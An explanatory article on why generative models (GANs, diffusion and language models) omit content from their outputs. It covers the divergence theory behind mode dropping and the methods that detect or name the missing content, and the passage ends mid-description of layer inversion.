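# What generative models fail to produce and what the gaps reveal about their internals

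## What it means for a generative model to leave something out

An image generator called a generative adversarial network (GAN) can learn to draw convincing churches from photographs but leave out the people in front of them. *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) compared one such network's pictures with its training photographs and found that the pictures had too few people, cars and fences.

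A generative model learns from a collection of examples to produce new samples that resemble them, such as pictures, video or text. An omission is content that appears in the examples but is absent, or far too rare, in the model's output. If a model omits people, for example, the network may have no machinery for drawing them, it may have the machinery but almost never use it, or its developers may have trained it to stop. Each cause implies something different about the network's internals, and the output alone is often not enough to tell them apart.

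### How a model produces a sample

The generator in a GAN turns a list of random numbers into a picture in a single pass, and different lists give different pictures. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method, which trains the generator against a second network, the discriminator. The discriminator receives a picture and outputs the probability that it is a real training example. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police.

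A diffusion model, the type behind many current text-to-image systems, starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at a time, often over dozens of steps, while a text prompt steers the result. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, the software draws one and appends it to the text, and the cycle repeats. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

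p(text) = p(token 1) × p(token 2 | token 1) × p(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

Omissions are easier to study in language models than in GANs, because researchers can compute the probability of a sentence that a language model never writes, whereas a GAN only produces samples without their probabilities.

All three kinds of model define a probability distribution over possible outputs, and training is meant to bring that distribution close to a target distribution. Researchers can only estimate the target from a finite set of real examples, so an omission is always relative to that reference set. For example, if a generator learned from photographs of empty churches, the lack of people in its images is not an omission, because the photographs had no people in them.

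Looking at samples is a poor way to find out what is missing. Bau and colleagues point out that samples show only what a GAN is "capable" of. If people belong in 1% of pictures, a faithful model will still produce a batch of 100 without any people about 37% of the time. Even 10,000 pictures without a person show only, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 0.03%. Borji (2021), in *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures*, lists the difficulty of judging diversity among the main limits of visual inspection. Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016), in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, add that omissions can make samples look better. A model that skips unusual examples produces more typical ones, and it can use more of its capacity to draw them well.

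### Cannot, does not, will not

In statistics, a mode is a peak in a distribution, but people who work on generative models use the word loosely for a kind of example. Mode dropping means leaving out whole kinds of example that the target distribution contains. It results from mode collapse, in which the model's output concentrates on a few kinds. In complete collapse, every input gives the same picture. Goodfellow (2017), in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, describes complete collapse as rare and partial collapse as common, with many pictures sharing the same colours or textures, or showing different views of the same dog.

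Neither term explains why a particular thing is missing. For that it helps to separate three claims.

The strictest meaning is that the model *cannot* produce the content, because it lies outside the generator's range, the set of all images the generator can output. Neither sampling nor a failure to reproduce a given photograph exactly can establish this. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) proves that if a generator has fewer input numbers than its pictures have pixel values, as is usual, its range has zero volume in the space of all pictures. It therefore misses almost every photograph, with or without people. The claim requires showing that nothing in the range comes *close* to a church with people, under a stated measure of distance. A search through the inputs that finds no close match is evidence for this, but the search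 may have stopped in the wrong place and missed one.

A model *does not* produce the content if some input yields it, but only with tiny probability. Showing this takes one input that works, which refutes "cannot", and enough samples to estimate the rate. *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples meets a criterion. If a single sample succeeds with probability q, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − q)^k. A prompt that succeeds 1% of the time will probably fail on one draw, but has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 draws.

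Wang and colleagues also show that a sampling setting can change which content a model produces. In diffusion models, guidance controls how strongly the prompt influences the output. On one benchmark, the image model SD3.5-Large scored best with strong guidance when it generated one sample per prompt. With more samples, moderate guidance scored higher than strong guidance, and eventually so did the weakest setting. Strong guidance made the model more reliable on some prompts but left more of the others without a single success in 256 tries. The network's weights were the same at every setting, so those failures were not evidence that the network lacked anything.

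A model *will not* produce the content if later training or a filter suppresses it. This claim is about how the gap arose, so testing it requires comparing the same model before and after the later training, or with the filter on and off. If the model produces the content at a reasonable rate without the intervention but not with it, the intervention is responsible. The three claims can overlap. Suppression may leave the content possible at a tiny probability, in which case "will not" is also "does not", or it may damage the network so much that no input produces the content. An outsider without access to the earlier version has little evidence about whether the content was suppressed.

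### Why an omission can cost little in training

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures the mismatch between the model and the examples. Whether an omission raises that number much depends on how the loss counts errors. The standard measure of mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln( P(x) / Q(x) ),

summed over all outcomes x. The order makes a difference, since P supplies the weights. With the data as P and the model as Q, this is the forward divergence. Maximum likelihood, which means choosing the model that gives the training examples the highest probability, is equivalent to minimising it, as Goodfellow sets out in the tutorial. Swapping the two gives the reverse divergence, in which the model's own output supplies the weights.

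Suppose that 90% of the data are of kind A and 10% of kind B, and that the model produces only A. Then:

- Forward KL: 0.9 ln(0.9/1) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0), which is infinite.
- Reverse KL: 1 × ln(1/0.9), about 0.105. Kind B has weight zero and drops out of the sum.
- Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of data and model from the 50–50 mixture of the two (here 95% A and 5% B): ½ [0.9 ln(0.9/0.95) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.05)] + ½ ln(1/0.95), about 0.036. Its maximum, for distributions with nothing in common, is ln 2, or 0.693.

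The original analysis of GANs used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is only about 5% of its maximum for a model that omits a tenth of the data. Omitting rarer content is penalized even less. If B were 1% of the data, dropping it would give a reverse KL of 0.010 and a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.0035. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on fast video generation, proves more generally that a model that reproduces one of several non-overlapping components perfectly and ignores the rest has a reverse KL loss of −ln of that component's share, however many others are missing.

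The forward divergence is infinite only when the model gives B a probability of exactly zero, so it is a weaker safeguard against omissions than it might seem. A model that produced B once in a million samples would have a forward KL of about 1.06, a real but finite penalty, and its users would probably never see a B.

All three divergences are zero only when the model matches the data, so leaving out B always adds some loss, and a model with enough capacity and perfect training would include B under any of them. In the example, moving just 1% of the output from A to B would cut the reverse KL from 0.105 to 0.071. But training on reverse KL estimates the loss from the model's own samples, and if none of them is a B, the estimate doesn't show that producing B would lower the loss. *Data-Forcing Distillation* (2026) identifies this as the core of the problem: once a model has dropped a mode,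 there is no gradient (the signal used to decide how to adjust the weights) to bring it back.

### Why real GANs depart from the theory

Goodfellow and colleagues derived the Jensen–Shannon result in 2014 under the idealised assumptions that the discriminator was the best possible one for the current generator and that both networks had unlimited capacity. For any picture x, the best discriminator outputs p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_model(x)). In the two-kind example, that is 1 for B and 0.9/1.9, about 0.47, for A. The generator makes only A, so the only score it receives is 0.47, which is close to even odds. Goodfellow and colleagues also warned that too many generator updates against an outdated discriminator could make the generator map many inputs to the same output, which they called "the Helvetica scenario". This was the first description of mode collapse in GANs, and by 2017 Goodfellow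 called it probably the most important problem in the field.

Arjovsky and Bottou showed that an ideal discriminator hinders the generator's training. Real and generated pictures both occupy thin slices of the space of possible pictures, and these slices rarely coincide, so a perfect discriminator can separate them. The Jensen–Shannon divergence then stays at its maximum of ln 2 however good the generated pictures look, and the generator receives no useful gradient. In their experiments, the gradient shrank by as much as five orders of magnitude within 4,000 discriminator updates.

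Practitioners had already switched to a different generator loss to avoid this. Arjovsky and Bottou derived that, when the discriminator is optimal, the gradient of this loss is that of the reverse KL minus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The subtracted term pushes the model away from the data, and in the two-kind example it reduces the total to about 0.033, less than a third of the reverse KL alone. On this account, GANs drop modes because the loss used in practice barely penalizes a missing mode.

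Real discriminators are also finite. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) proved that a discriminator with a limited number of parameters cannot reliably distinguish the full target distribution from a finite list of examples whose length grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. A generator can therefore pass the discriminator's test with a limited variety of outputs, even if the discriminator gets more training data. *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (Arora and Zhang, 2017) then looked for this effect in practice with a test based on the birthday paradox. Twenty-three people are enough for an even chance of a shared birthday because there are only 365 days. Similarly, near-duplicates in a modest batch of generated pictures indicate that the generator draws from a small pool of distinct pictures. The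 test found fairly small pools in well-known GANs.

Goodfellow blamed the training procedure for the missing modes, not the choice of divergence. *f-GAN* (Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka, 2016) had shown how to train a GAN-style generator on any member of a large family of divergences, including forward KL, and GANs trained on forward KL still settled on a few modes. GANs also settled on fewer modes than their capacity allowed, whereas reverse KL favours as many as the model can fit. In theory, the generator should be the one that does best against a discriminator that always adapts to it, but in practice each generator update is made against the current discriminator. The best response to a fixed discriminator is to produce only the picture it rates most real.

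Experiments by Metz and colleagues support this reading. They trained a small GAN on data in eight clusters arranged in a circle. The generator moved from cluster to cluster as the discriminator caught up with it, and never covered more than one at a time. On a harder dataset with 1,000 kinds of image, a standard GAN with a small discriminator covered about 31 of them on average. When each generator update took account of the discriminator's next ten steps, coverage rose to about 327. Doubling the size of the discriminator raised it to 628 without look-ahead and 817 with it. The training procedure clearly matters, and so does the discriminator's capacity, which is the limit that Arora and colleagues analysed. A GAN can therefore drop modes for reasons that the divergence does not capture, though these results don't rule out the divergence as a cause in general.

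### Rarity, capacity and later training

Some omissions begin with the data. De Mitri, Wang and Huber (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, list sparse and imbalanced data among the reasons GANs lack diversity. Diffusion models also produce poor results on uncommon content. *Self-Improving Diffusion Classifiers with Minority Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes this to the standard training loss, which favours the dense regions of the data.

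When a model is too small to fit its data, the loss influences whether the error appears as bad samples or as missing ones. Goodfellow illustrates this with a target that has two separate peaks and a model that can form only one. Under forward KL, the model spreads over both peaks and also produces samples from the empty space between them. Under reverse KL, it fits one peak well and misses the other.

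Later training can narrow a model that started out broad. Distillation trains a fast student model to do in a few steps what a slower teacher model does in many. Wang and colleagues compared five students with their teachers on four benchmarks. Every student was ahead with one sample per prompt, but within 256 samples the teacher had overtaken the student in 16 of the 20 comparisons. To find the cause, they trained students from the same teacher on the same images and varied only the loss. A loss that had the student follow a shortened version of the teacher's path from noise to image preserved variety. Two others, one purely adversarial and one that added an adversarial term to a reverse-KL objective, left students less varied than the teacher. Because both include an adversarial term, the comparison doesn't show whether reverse KL alone reduces variety. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*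 (2026) gives a theoretical argument that reverse KL's narrowing effect disappears when the teacher's distribution is nearly flat, though the paper's language-model experiments did not show the average spread increasing.

In later training, language models often undergo standard reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers that it has generated itself. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) explains that this method relies on reverse KL because reverse KL requires only the model's own samples. Using only those samples can also narrow the range of answers.

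## Finding and naming what is missing from a model's images

To trace an omission to one of these causes, researchers must first notice that something is missing and then identify it. Several widely used tests show that a model's images vary less than real ones, or cover less of their range, but not what is missing.

### Counting distinct pictures

In Arora and Zhang's birthday test, a researcher generates a batch of s pictures, and a program picks out the 20 or so most similar pairs. A person then checks those pairs for duplicates. If about half of batches that size contain a duplicate, the generator can produce on the order of s² distinct pictures.

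The square appears because a batch of s pictures contains about s²/2 pairs. If the generator picks evenly from N pictures, each pair matches with probability 1/N, and the chance of at least one match is about

1 − exp(−s² / 2N).

If a model draws from a pool of N equally likely pictures, the chance that a batch of s pictures contains a duplicate reaches 50% when N is about 0.72 s². Reaching 50% at a batch size of 400 therefore suggests a pool of about 115,000 pictures, which Arora and Zhang round up to 400², or 160,000.

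That result came from DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN trained on more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities. Its pool of faces was smaller than its training set, although the duplicates were not copies of training photographs. A different design, ALI, needed batches of about 1,000 to produce duplicates, which implies a pool of around a million faces. This is five times the training set but still few, given how much human faces vary.

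Researchers can run the test on each class separately if the generator takes a class label as input. Arora and Zhang did this with a GAN trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs with 6,000 in each of ten classes. Batches of about 500 images were needed to produce a duplicate for aeroplanes, birds, deer and ships, but batches of only 50 were needed for automobiles and frogs. The model could therefore produce about 2,500 different automobile pictures, less than half the 6,000 real ones in the dataset.

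The estimate assumes that the generator produces each image in its pool about equally often. If a single picture made up 10% of the output, a batch of 20 would contain it at least twice about 61% of the time, however varied the other 90% was. Arora and Zhang accept this because such a concentration is itself a fault. The test also needs sharp pictures. When they tried it on a generator of bedroom images, the most similar pairs were mostly corrupted images with the same noise pattern. These corrupted images made up about 5% of the output.

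A more serious limitation for finding omissions is that the test doesn't use the real images. A generator that could produce a billion distinct images of churches, but none with people, would pass easily.

### Measuring coverage with nearest neighbours

Precision and recall compare the two sets of pictures directly. Precision is the share of generated pictures that look like real ones, and recall is the share of real pictures that the model could plausibly have produced. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, gave the version that most researchers now use. It works as follows:

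1. Run 50,000 real and 50,000 generated pictures through an image classifier and keep the numbers from one of its last layers. These are the picture's features, and pictures with similar content have similar features.
2. Treat each picture's features as a point in space. Around each generated point, draw a sphere that just reaches its third-nearest generated neighbour. Together, the spheres approximate the region that the model covers.
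3. Recall is the fraction of real points inside that region. Precision comes from drawing the spheres around the real points and counting the generated points inside them.

If a church generator never draws people, photographs with a crowd in front of the church should fall outside the region and lower the recall. But a photograph with one small figure may have nearly the same features as one with no people, and so count as covered.

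Kynkäänniemi and colleagues tested the measure using truncation, which restricts a generator's random inputs to values near the average and so trades variety for quality. With full truncation, the face generator StyleGAN had high precision and zero recall. As they relaxed the truncation, recall rose and precision fell, as expected.

*Rarity Score* (2022) points out that recall can be too high because an isolated generated picture gets a very large sphere, which can take in many real pictures. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020) introduced an alternative called coverage. It avoids this problem by drawing the spheres around the real pictures, which have fewer outliers, and counting how many spheres contain a generated picture.

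Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, tested six such pairs of measures on artificial data with known defects. In one test, they removed nine of ten modes from the generated data. Recall fell as it should when the modes disappeared one at a time, but failed the test when all nine gradually became rarer together. This is probably because a rare mode still contributes a few generated points, which are far enough apart that their spheres cover the real ones. Recall is thus a poor guide to content that a model still produces, but far too rarely. Coverage passed both versions, but failed a test in which the generated data first lacked some modes and later contained invented ones.

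Every measure failed many of the tests, and Räisä and colleagues concluded that none can show whether a model is good in absolute terms, rather than just better than another model. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) proposed modified measures in response. The older measures are still used. *Velocity Scaling in Flow Matching* (2026), for example, reports precision, recall and coverage alongside the Fréchet Inception Distance, the most common score.

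### Why a single score hides the missing content

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) also starts from a classifier's features, usually those of a network called Inception. It reduces each set of pictures to the average of its features, μ, and their covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. With r for real and g for generated,

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½),

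where Tr means the sum of the diagonal entries. Lower is better. If the features are uncorrelated, the formula simplifies to a sum with one term per feature: the squared difference between the two averages plus the squared difference between the two standard deviations. A shortfall in one feature and an equal shortfall in another then give exactly the same score. The addition erases the information about which content is missing.

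FID can be good at detecting that a whole class is missing. *What FID Hides* (Chen, 2026) compared sets of 200 CIFAR-10 photographs after removing two of the ten classes from one set. A statistical test based on FID detected the difference in 93% of trials, compared with 86% for coverage and 10% for recall. But the score did not help identify which two classes were missing.

Other losses of variety barely affect FID. When Chen moved every picture's features 5% of the way towards the average, the FID test detected the change in only 8% of trials, close to the 5% expected by chance, while recall detected it in 68%. FID also stays the same if the real and generated sets are swapped, so it cannot distinguish too little variety from too much. Chen's own measure distinguishes them with a positive or negative sign, but it doesn't identify the missing content either.

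Nor does a low FID mean that the pictures are good. Chen adjusted 512 images of visual noise until the average and covariance of their features matched those of real photographs. The noise scored 24.7, while 512 real photographs that Chen had set aside scored 58.6. (Small samples inflate FID, which is why real photographs do not score close to zero.)

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found a less artificial example in BigGAN, a GAN trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet photographs. Its images of lemons and broccoli had good FIDs but very low recall. Photographs of lemons differ little from one another, so a model can miss much of their variation without much effect on its FID.

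One way to name what is missing is to use class labels. The Classification Accuracy Score, which Borji describes, comes from training a classifier only on generated images and testing it on real ones. If the classifier does badly on real lemons, the generated lemons were probably unlike them. This method can identify classes that the generator captures badly, but only among the labels the generator uses. It would not reveal that a generator that only makes images of churches leaves out the people in them.

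### Counting objects

Bau and colleagues looked for missing objects with a segmentation network, which labels every pixel of a picture with the object it belongs to. Their network recognised 336 object classes, including beds, curtains and people. They ran it on 10,000 training photographs and 10,000 generated pictures, then plotted the average area in pixels that each class occupied in the two sets side by side. If a class's bar is much shorter for the generated pictures than for the photographs, the model underproduces that object.

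They also condensed each comparison into one number, the Fréchet Segmentation Distance (FSD). The formula is that of FID, with pixel counts per object class in place of the classifier's features:

FSD = ‖μ_g − μ_t‖² + Tr(Σ_g + Σ_t − 2(Σ_g Σ_t)^½).

Here μ_t and Σ_t are the average and covariance of the pixel counts in the training photographs, and μ_g and Σ_g are those in the generated pictures. Bau and colleagues applied it to three GANs, all trained on the same collection of bedroom photographs:

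| Pictures compared with real bedrooms | FSD | Objects with too little area |
|---|---|---|
| WGAN-GP | 428.4 | beds, curtains, cushions |
| Progressive GAN | 85.2 | people, cushions, carpets, lamps, several kinds of furniture |
| StyleGAN | 22.6 | doors, wardrobes, people |
| A second sample of real bedrooms | 5.57 | only sampling noise |

The last row is a control. Two samples from the same collection never match exactly, and chance alone produces a distance of 5.57. StyleGAN's score is about four times that, so its bedrooms still differ measurably from real ones, while WGAN-GP's score is 77 times the chance level. For church photographs, the chance level was 2.57.

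The same method showed that Progressive GANs left out chairs and stove exhausts in kitchens, and coffee tables and ottomans in living rooms. Bau and colleagues also used it to find the people, cars and fences missing from the churches.

The chart is more informative than the FSD, because large objects dominate the distance. Suppose beds fill 20% of an average bedroom picture and lamps fill 0.5%. A model that draws beds 10% too small is off by 2 percentage points, while one that never draws a lamp is off by only 0.5. The first term of the formula squares these errors, so the undersized beds add 16 times as much to it as the missing lamps.

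Average area also depends on both how often people appear and how large they are. People who fill 2% of the frame in half of the pictures give the same average as people who fill 1% in all of them. Telling whether a short bar means fewer people or smaller ones therefore requires counting the pictures that contain a person.

Rarity does not fully explain which objects disappeared. People are more common than fountains in the church photographs, yet the generator omitted people more than fountains. Bau and colleagues did not establish why, but they suspected that GANs omit objects that are hard to draw. When they reconstructed individual photographs with a technique called layer inversion, the people were missing rather than badly drawn.

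### Replacing the list of objects with learned concepts

A list of 336 objects has no entry for the white space on a page or the shadow under a dog. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Bohacek, Fel and colleagues, 2025) replaces the list with concepts that a network learned on its own.

Bohacek and colleagues started from DINOv2, a vision network trained on images without labels, which turns each small patch of a picture into a list of features. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each list as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. The dictionary had 32,000 items, or concepts, of which the autoencoder could use only five for each patch. It learned these concepts, which nobody chose in advance, by reconstructing the features of 1.28 million ImageNet photographs. Ordinary sparse autoencoders can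 learn quite different dictionaries when training starts from a different random seed. To limit this variation, the researchers required each item to be a weighted average of features from real images.

The comparison used 10,000 captioned pictures from LAION-5B, a large collection of images and captions from the web. Four text-to-image models each generated a picture for every caption. The models were Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky, all trained at least partly on LAION-5B. The autoencoder then measured how strongly each concept was active in each picture, real or generated.

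For each concept k, the score is

δ(k) = σ(average activation in generated pictures − average activation in real pictures),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 means that the two averages are equal. Bohacek and colleagues call a concept suppressed if its score is below 0.1 and exaggerated if it is above 0.9. Working backwards, the gap between the averages is ln(δ/(1 − δ)), so a δ of 0.1 means a gap of ln(1/9), or about −2.2.

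The paper calls the activation "energy" but uses the word inconsistently. In its formula for probability, as in physics, higher energy means lower probability, so a concept with more energy in the generated pictures would be rarer there. In the results and the formula above, more energy means more of the concept. The paper also defines δ in two lines that follow opposite conventions, and an appendix on sampling error subtracts the averages in the reverse order. Anyone who reuses the score should first check its sign on a concept whose answer they already know.

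The gap that each cutoff represents also depends on the sigmoid's temperature. Bohacek and colleagues used a temperature of 0.8 for the main histograms. If they divided the gap by 0.8 before applying the sigmoid, as is usual, a δ of 0.1 corresponds to a gap of about −1.8.

A bigger problem is that the score depends on the absolute gap, which cannot be large for rare concepts. Activations are never negative, so a concept's average activation cannot fall by more than its value in the real pictures. A concept that appears in 1% of photographs with an activation of 10 has an average of 0.1, so a model that never produced it would score 0.475, far above the cutoff of 0.1. Yet the paper's suppressed concepts include bird feeders, which can't be common in web images. The published scores therefore probably involve some rescaling that the formula omits (an appendix mentions normalisation). Dividing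 the generated average by the real one would avoid the problem, but the values would be noisy for very rare concepts.

### What the four models left out

All four models suppressed some concepts and exaggerated others, but the tail of suppressed concepts was longer. Skewness, which is negative when the longer tail is on the low side, was −0.54 for Stable Diffusion 2.1, −0.40 for both Stable Diffusion 1.5 and PixArt, and −0.23 for Kandinsky.

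Bohacek and colleagues then asked whether different models have the same gaps. Stable Diffusion 1.5's scores had a correlation of 0.82 with those of version 2.1, which has a similar architecture and training process, but only 0.41 with PixArt's and 0.46 with Kandinsky's. All four models learned from overlapping data, so the data alone cannot explain the pattern.

Even the lower correlations may overstate the agreement. Every model's score subtracts the same real averages, so any chance error in those averages pushes all four scores in the same direction. Differences in settings could make the models appear to agree less than they do. Kandinsky ran with weaker guidance than the other three and twice as many steps, and Wang and colleagues showed that the guidance setting alone can change what a model leaves out. PixArt generated 512-by-512-pixel images from a version built for 1,024.

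All four models failed to produce solid white areas on documents, even when the caption asked for them. Pans were missing only from Kandinsky's pictures. The exaggerated concepts included palm trees, wood-textured backgrounds and dark shadows under animals. Bohacek and colleagues looked for an exaggeration unique to one model and found no clear case.

They also tried to get the models to draw two of the missing concepts, bird feeders in Kandinsky and glossy DVDs in Stable Diffusion 1.5. For each concept, a language model wrote 50 prompts, and the image model generated five pictures per prompt. The autoencoder ranked the pictures, and people reviewed them all. Parts of the object sometimes appeared, such as the string of a bird feeder or the hole in a disc, but the models generally failed to produce the whole thing. Each model could draw the object the other missed, so the prompts were workable.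 This is good evidence that the scores had identified real weaknesses, but weaker evidence that the models *cannot* draw these objects. Even zero successes in 250 pictures would be consistent with a true success rate as high as 1.2%, at 95% confidence.

Combinations of concepts can also be missing. Bohacek and colleagues recorded which concepts occur in the same picture. The models' pictures contained about as many co-occurring pairs as the real ones, but a substantial share of the pairs were different. A model could therefore produce every concept at the right frequency and still leave out some combinations, such as cats on sofas.

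Concepts active in more of the real pictures tended to have smaller gaps, while rare ones, especially suppressed ones, had larger gaps. Bohacek and colleagues infer that many omissions stem from the long tail of the training data, and suggest giving rare examples more weight in training. This fits the theoretical point that a model is penalized little for dropping rare content. But they measured rarity in their sample of 10,000 pictures, not in the models' full training data. The average for a concept that appears in only a handful of those pictures is unreliable, so some large gaps among rare concepts could be noise. Splitting the real pictures in half and scoring one half against the other, much as Bau and colleagues did, would show how many are. The more common of two objects can also be the one that disappears, as in the case of the people and the fountains.

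Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of outputs to favour the one people preferred. Bohacek and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a version trained with DPO. For each caption, they measured the distance between the concept activations of the generated picture and those of the real one. With DPO, the median distance was lower and the distances varied less. They conclude that preference training brought the model's concepts closer to those of real images. This is surprising because other researchers have argued that such training makes outputs less diverse.

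However, a model can also shorten this distance by producing less varied pictures. Suppose a concept's activation has variance v among all the pictures that suit a caption. A faithful model generates its picture independently of the real one, so the squared difference between their activations averages 2v. If a model always produced the average activation, the squared difference would average only v. The DPO result could therefore reflect fewer omissions, a narrower range of pictures, or both. Comparing each concept's δ between the two versions would test more directly whether any missing content came back.

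### Newer image models

The four models in that study date from 2022 and 2023, and image generators have improved a lot since then. Most of the evidence on newer models comes from a different kind of test, in which researchers prompt for something specific and check whether it appears in the image.

*ACVA-Bench* (2026) asked six models to depict 150 abstract concepts and graded whether the pictures conveyed the meaning. GPT-Image-2 passed on 90.4% of its pictures, and Qwen-Image on 12.7%. Qwen-Image-2.0 passed about half the time overall, but only 25% of the time on concepts related to communication between people. GPT-Image-2 also did worse on these concepts, passing 83% of the time, compared with 91% for physical concepts and emotions. *Diff-Aid* (2026) proposes a method for making models follow prompts more closely and tests it on FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5. It reports that a request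 for exactly five stop signs failed both with and without the method, and that rare or ambiguous requests, such as a yarrow flower or a "hot dog", also caused problems.

These results suggest that omissions persist but now depend heavily on the model, and that the best models omit little of what people think to ask for. However, such benchmarks test only for requested content. A prompt for a bedroom usually doesn't mention a wardrobe, so a model that never draws one could still get a perfect score. Detecting that omission requires comparing a large set of generated bedrooms with a large set of real ones, as both Bau's and Bohacek's methods do.

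### Fixed labels or learned concepts

With a fixed list, the meaning of each label is known in advance, and researchers can measure the segmentation network's accuracy on hand-labelled photographs. The results are also easy to repeat on another model. However, the list limits what researchers can find. If a church generator left out gravestones and the list had no class for them, the chart would show no deficit, or perhaps a small one under another label.

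Learned concepts can capture textures, backgrounds and shadows that nobody would have thought to list, but someone then has to name them. Bohacek and colleagues named their published examples by hand, after looking at the pictures and regions that activated each concept most. They also tried automating this with GPT-4o. In one test, the concept was the wooden background behind a ring. Given the picture with a heatmap over the wood, GPT-4o described the ring, and more detailed instructions did not help. It gave the right answer only when the researchers hid everything except the active region. *ConceptScope* (2025), which uses a sparse autoencoder to look for biases in image datasets, also gives GPT-4o the pictures that activate each concept most, together with masks of the relevant regions.

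A naming error of this kind turns a true finding into a false one. For example, a study could report that a model has stopped drawing rings when the missing content is actually wood.

Testing many concepts can also produce false omissions. If 1% of 32,000 concepts crossed the cutoff by chance, 320 would wrongly look like omissions. It is sensible to use learned concepts to find candidates, then confirm each one on new images with a detector built for that object or with human counts. The bird-feeder experiment partly did this.

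### Errors in the measuring network

The main objection to all of these methods is that they rely on a second network to interpret the images, and that network has gaps too. In the simplest case, it never learned to recognise the content. Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses any concept that DINOv2 and the autoencoder represent poorly. Their autoencoder learned its dictionary from ImageNet, which contains mainly photographs of objects and animals. They applied it to web images, which include documents and advertisements, so the method misses any omission that the dictionary doesn't cover.

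Switching to a different recognition network may not help. *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) argues that networks trained for recognition learn to ignore differences in texture and sharpness, because a blurred picture of a dog still has the label "dog". Versions of FID that use newer networks, such as DINO or CLIP (which matches images with text), have the same weakness. In *ACVA-Bench*, the graders' scores barely correlated with an automatic measure of similarity between picture and concept, with correlations between 0.06 and 0.23 within each model.

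*Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?* (2026) reports that features from a fairly small network, trained on 90,000 examples to tell real faces from generated ones, tracked perceived quality better than general-purpose features did. This is promising for judging realism but less obviously useful for finding omissions, because such a network can distinguish the two by detecting tiny artefacts, without representing whether a person is wearing glasses.

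The opposite error is a false omission, in which the model draws the object but the measuring network fails to recognise it. This can happen because generated pictures differ from photographs in style as well as content. *Scientific Image Synthesis* (2026) found that pictures from Nanobanana-Pro, a recent Google model, formed a group completely separate from real images in CLIP's features, even when their content matched. The pictures also had an unnatural digital sharpness. If a concept's activation is sensitive to such differences in style, its average will shift even when no content is missing. Similarly, a segmentation network might label a smeared human figure as part of a wall. Bau and colleagues could partly guard against this error because they could see in their reconstructions that the people were gone, not just distorted.

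Suppose a detector finds 90% of the people in real photographs but only 60% of those in generated pictures. A model that drew people exactly as often as they occur in the data would then appear to draw a third too few. Researchers can correct for this by labeling a few hundred pictures of each kind by hand to measure the two detection rates, then dividing each raw count by its own rate. Any shortfall that remains after the correction is much more likely to come from the generator.

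## Telling whether an image model cannot draw something or only rarely does

If none of n generated churches has people in front of it, the true rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. At a true rate of q, the chance that none of the n pictures shows people there is (1 − q)^n, which falls to 5% when q is about 3/n (−ln 0.05 is about 3). For 10,000 pictures the limit is therefore 0.03%, and a larger batch lowers it but never brings it to zero.

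An image model that seems unable to draw something sometimes succeeds when given more tries. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) compared Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a version trained with reinforcement learning on prompts about objects, counts, colours and positions. The trained version solved 20 test prompts that the base model missed in all of 128 tries. By the 3/n rule, the base model's success rate on each was probably below 2.3%. When given 1,024 tries per prompt, the base model solved 10 of the 20. Its success rate on each of the other 10 is probably below about 0.3%, but it's still unclear whether it can't draw them or only rarely does.

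Some of those zeros may be judging errors. A picture counted as correct only if two automatic judges both passed it, and one of them, an object detector, missed more of the base model's correct pictures than of the trained version's. But human judges also found a large gap on prompts that specify a position, such as one object to the left of another. They found a correct picture among eight from the base model for only 52% of these prompts, while a single picture from the trained version was correct for 92%.

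### Searching for an input that works

Researchers can take a photograph that contains a person and search for an input that reproduces it, rather than generating images until a person appears. In the simplest form of this search, called inversion, gradient descent adjusts a GAN's input numbers z to make the picture G(z) as close as possible to the photograph x. If the search succeeds, the generator can make the picture, but a failure could mean either that the generator cannot make it or that the search got stuck.

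Bau and colleagues tried this on a 15-layer Progressive GAN, using 100 pictures that the GAN itself had made. A perfect z existed for every one of them, but the search recovered neither z nor the picture accurately. They therefore developed layer inversion, which solves an easier problem. It splits the generator into a few early layers, g_1 to g_n, and a late part, G_f:

G(z) = G_f(g_n(… g_1(z))).

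The early layers turn z into an intermediate representation r, and G_f draws the picture from r. In normal use, r only takes values that the early layers can compute. Layer inversion allows other values too. Everything that G can draw, G_f can also draw, so anything outside the range of G_f is outside the range of G. The method has four steps:

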